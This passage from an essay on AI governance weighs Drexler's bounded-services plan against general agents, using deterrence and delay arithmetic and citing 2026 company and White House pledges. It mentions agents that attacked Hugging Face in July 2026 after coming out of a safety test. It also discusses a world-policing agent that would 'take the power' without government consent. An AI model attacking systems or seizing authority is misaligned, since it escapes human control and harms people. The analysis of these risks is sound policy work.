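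Political will can also change quickly. In late 2024 Drexler argued that the prospect of AI transforming military and economic affairs calls for new national strategies, and that governments should prepare to pivot. Preparing options makes sense even if no government would adopt them today, because a serious accident could make leaders willing to act. They would then need a detailed plan, which people can develop without waiting for anyone's consent.

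### How much coordination the plan needs

The amount of coordination that the plan needs depends on how useful a general agent would be. Suppose a company would gain an amount *G* by secretly building one, that inspectors would catch it with probability *q*, and that it would then pay a penalty *F*. A company that cares only about money will hold back if

*q* × *F* > *G*

The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter the company.

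| Gain from building a general agent | Inspectors catch one builder in five | Inspectors catch four in five |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | $125 billion |

If a general agent adds little to what services can do, an ordinary regulator could use ordinary fines to deter companies from building one. If it is worth $100 billion, even a regulator with good inspectors would have to threaten a penalty that would bankrupt almost any company. Every government would also have to be willing to impose that penalty on its own most successful firms. Catching four in five builders instead of one in five cuts the necessary penalty by three-quarters, but a thousandfold increase in the gain from building an agent raises it a thousandfold.

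Drexler's defenders therefore can't fall back on assuming restraint if his argument about value fails. Restraint is easy to get if general agents add little value, and the plan then hardly needs coordination. If they add a lot, the plan depends almost entirely on coordination, and Ngo's doubts about coordination are most justified in that case.

The calculation leaves out builders whom no penalty would deter. A fanatic may not care about punishment, and someone who expects to rule the world doesn't expect to be punished. Defences matter most against these builders, and could also deter some of them, because an attempt to seize power is less tempting if it will obviously fail.

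But defenders need time to build the defences, and they get it only if those who could build a general agent hold back. The plan is still possible, because this restraint has to last only until the defences work. It has to come early, though, before the services that would help to verify it are very good.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Defenders of a services plan can also reply that if the objection defeats their plan, it seems to defeat every other plan too. Even if a careful laboratory learned how to give a general agent good goals and built one, someone else could still build a dangerous one a year later.

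In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, one person objected that AI services are only a local solution, with no built-in way to prevent other people from creating agents. Another replied that any safe AI has this problem. An AI with good goals will tend to improve more slowly than a careless builder's AI, because its goal is more complicated and human oversight takes time. It therefore needs a head start to stop dangerous AI systems while they are still weak. AI services also need a head start, which should be easier to get if they arrive before general agents.

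How long a head start lasts depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose services start out 100 times as capable as the first general agent. If the services' capability doubles every year and the agent's triples, the agent catches up after about 11 years. If the agent's capability grows tenfold every year instead, it catches up in under three. Ngo expects agents to improve faster, so on his view any lead eventually disappears. The second commenter's argument can still work if the defenders stop the agent while they are ahead, but they would have to do this for every new agent.

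Critics can answer that a well-designed general agent might stop later builders where services could not. It could look for dangerous projects worldwide and act against them at once. Security services would do this only if people told them to, and people might disagree, hesitate or lose interest. The agent would replace the coordination that Ngo thinks people are bad at.

This is a real difference, but it has more to do with authority than with ability. If governments gave such an agent the legal power to inspect data centres and shut them down, they could give the same power to a set of security services. The agent has an advantage mainly when governments haven't agreed, and then it would have to take the power.

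Drexler sees several difficulties with a plan in which one agent takes control of the world and optimises the future according to human values. Defining those values in a way that people would generally accept seems impossible to him, as does building a system that people would trust to optimise the world. The attempt could also provoke powerful countries into attacking first, and a frightened rival might rush to build an agent of its own.

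His criticisms apply less to an agent that only prevents people from building dangerous AI and otherwise leaves them alone, because its makers wouldn't need a complete account of human values. But it would still need enough power to enforce its rule against every country, so people would have to trust it, and powerful governments would have reason to stop its makers.

Someone who rejects the services plan because somebody will build a general agent anyway should also doubt any plan that begins with one good agent, unless that agent would police everybody else. But this doesn't make the services plan adequate, because every available plan might fail.

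Drexler suggests that superintelligent-level services could help to solve the problem of controlling general agents, so people could start with services and build a well-designed agent later if they needed one. Returning to services after a general agent had taken charge would be much harder, and might be impossible. This is a good reason to start with services, even for someone who expects to need an agent in the end.

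### What a delay is worth

Restraint can be useful even if it is incomplete and eventually breaks down. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that someone builds a general agent strong enough to do great harm. The table shows the chance that nobody has done so after a given time.

| Chance per year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | Almost zero |
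| 25% | 56% | 24% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 8% |

In the long run the objection is nearly always right. Even if the chance that somebody builds a general agent is only 5% a year, there is a 92% chance that it happens within 50 years. But if the defences take two years to build, cutting the annual chance from 50% to 10% raises the probability that they are ready before that happens from 25% to 81%.

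The annual chance could fall this far without stopping every builder. If ten independent builders each have a 6.7% chance per year of building a general agent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 50%. If seven of them drop out, it falls to 19%. If all ten remain but each becomes half as likely to build one, it falls to 29%. If seven drop out and the other three become half as likely, it falls to about 10%.

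Assuming a constant annual chance is probably too optimistic, because building a general agent should get cheaper. Suppose it costs $10 billion today and the cost halves every year. A company with $100 million could afford it in under seven years, and a person with $100,000 in about 17. If the cost halves every six months, these times fall to just over three and just over eight years. An agreement among the few organisations that can afford $10 billion would therefore last several years at most before someone outside it could build a general agent. The agreement might also slow the fall in cost, since the richest developers do much of the research that makes AI cheaper.

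Selling services might cause some delay. Another commenter on Shah's summary argued that money and researchers devoted to bounded services can't also go toward an unbounded agent. A successful services company that expected to win the market gradually would also have less reason to gamble on winning it all at once. But the commenter worried that people might spend less on safety because the danger seemed remote, and that a builder might need only to upgrade the system that coordinates the services to get a general agent. The second worry looks more serious now that companies sell models that can plan and use tools, because much of the money spent on services also improves the parts of an agent.

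Ngo thinks superintelligent-level services are much less likely than general agents to cause an existential catastrophe, so he wants technical safety researchers to concentrate on agents. Reducing a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by five percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths lowers it by only 4.5. He is less confident of this recommendation than of his other claims. By the same arithmetic, a measure that made general agents only slightly less likely could be worth more than one that made services almost perfectly safe, which is a reason to delay general agents.

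Delay also has drawbacks, including the loss of some of the growth that Sytsma estimated an economy would give up by keeping AI as a tool. Restraint can also be dangerous if only the most careful builders hold back.

Suppose ten builders are racing, and each is equally likely to finish first. Eight are careful, and each of their agents would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Two are reckless, and each of their agents would have a 50% chance. The risk from the first agent is then 14%. If the eight careful builders drop out, it rises to 50%. Dropping out would lower the risk only if people used the extra time to make a reckless builder's agent nearly three-quarters less likely to cause a disaster.

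This calculation makes staying in the race look better than it is. A careful builder who finishes first does not stop reckless builders from finishing later, unless it uses its agent to police them, which raises all the difficulties Drexler describes. The 5% figure may also be too low, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test designed to make OpenAI's models safer.

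### What companies and governments promised in 2026

Anthropic seems to have followed similar reasoning in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful. But if every company in a close race reasons this way, none will pause, and close races are when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

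Support for a slower pace grew later in the year. A July letter was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can take that step alone, but the other two depend on rivals and foreign governments.

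On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, so companies had little reason to expect the government to slow them down.

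Evaluators and auditors could make it easier to find out what a company is building, which would raise *q* in the earlier formula. But the accord sets no legal penalty, so *F* consists mostly of embarrassment and lost customers. A promise like this can hold when breaking it brings little benefit, but it gives much less protection if a general agent turns out to be worth billions.

These promises also concern how fast and how carefully companies work, not whether they should build general agents. A company could admit the evaluators, hire the auditor, take an extra year and still finish with a general agent. The slower pace would help defenders prepare, but it isn't the restraint that the services plan's supporters say they are assuming.

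Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes much closer to that. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He wants people to build other kinds of AI instead of AGI and superintelligence. He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and favours powerful tools that lack this combination. The result would resemble a services world, but Aguirre wants laws to bring it about and doesn't expect general agents to be unattractive.

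His proposal still depends on the political will that Ngo doubts. A law would also need a clear boundary, and Drexler says there is none between safe services and unsafe agents. Aguirre would limit the computing power that developers may use, which inspectors can measure much more easily than a system's goals. This limit could stop companies from training the strongest models, but it would do less to stop someone from giving a model below the limit an open-ended goal and leaving it to run.
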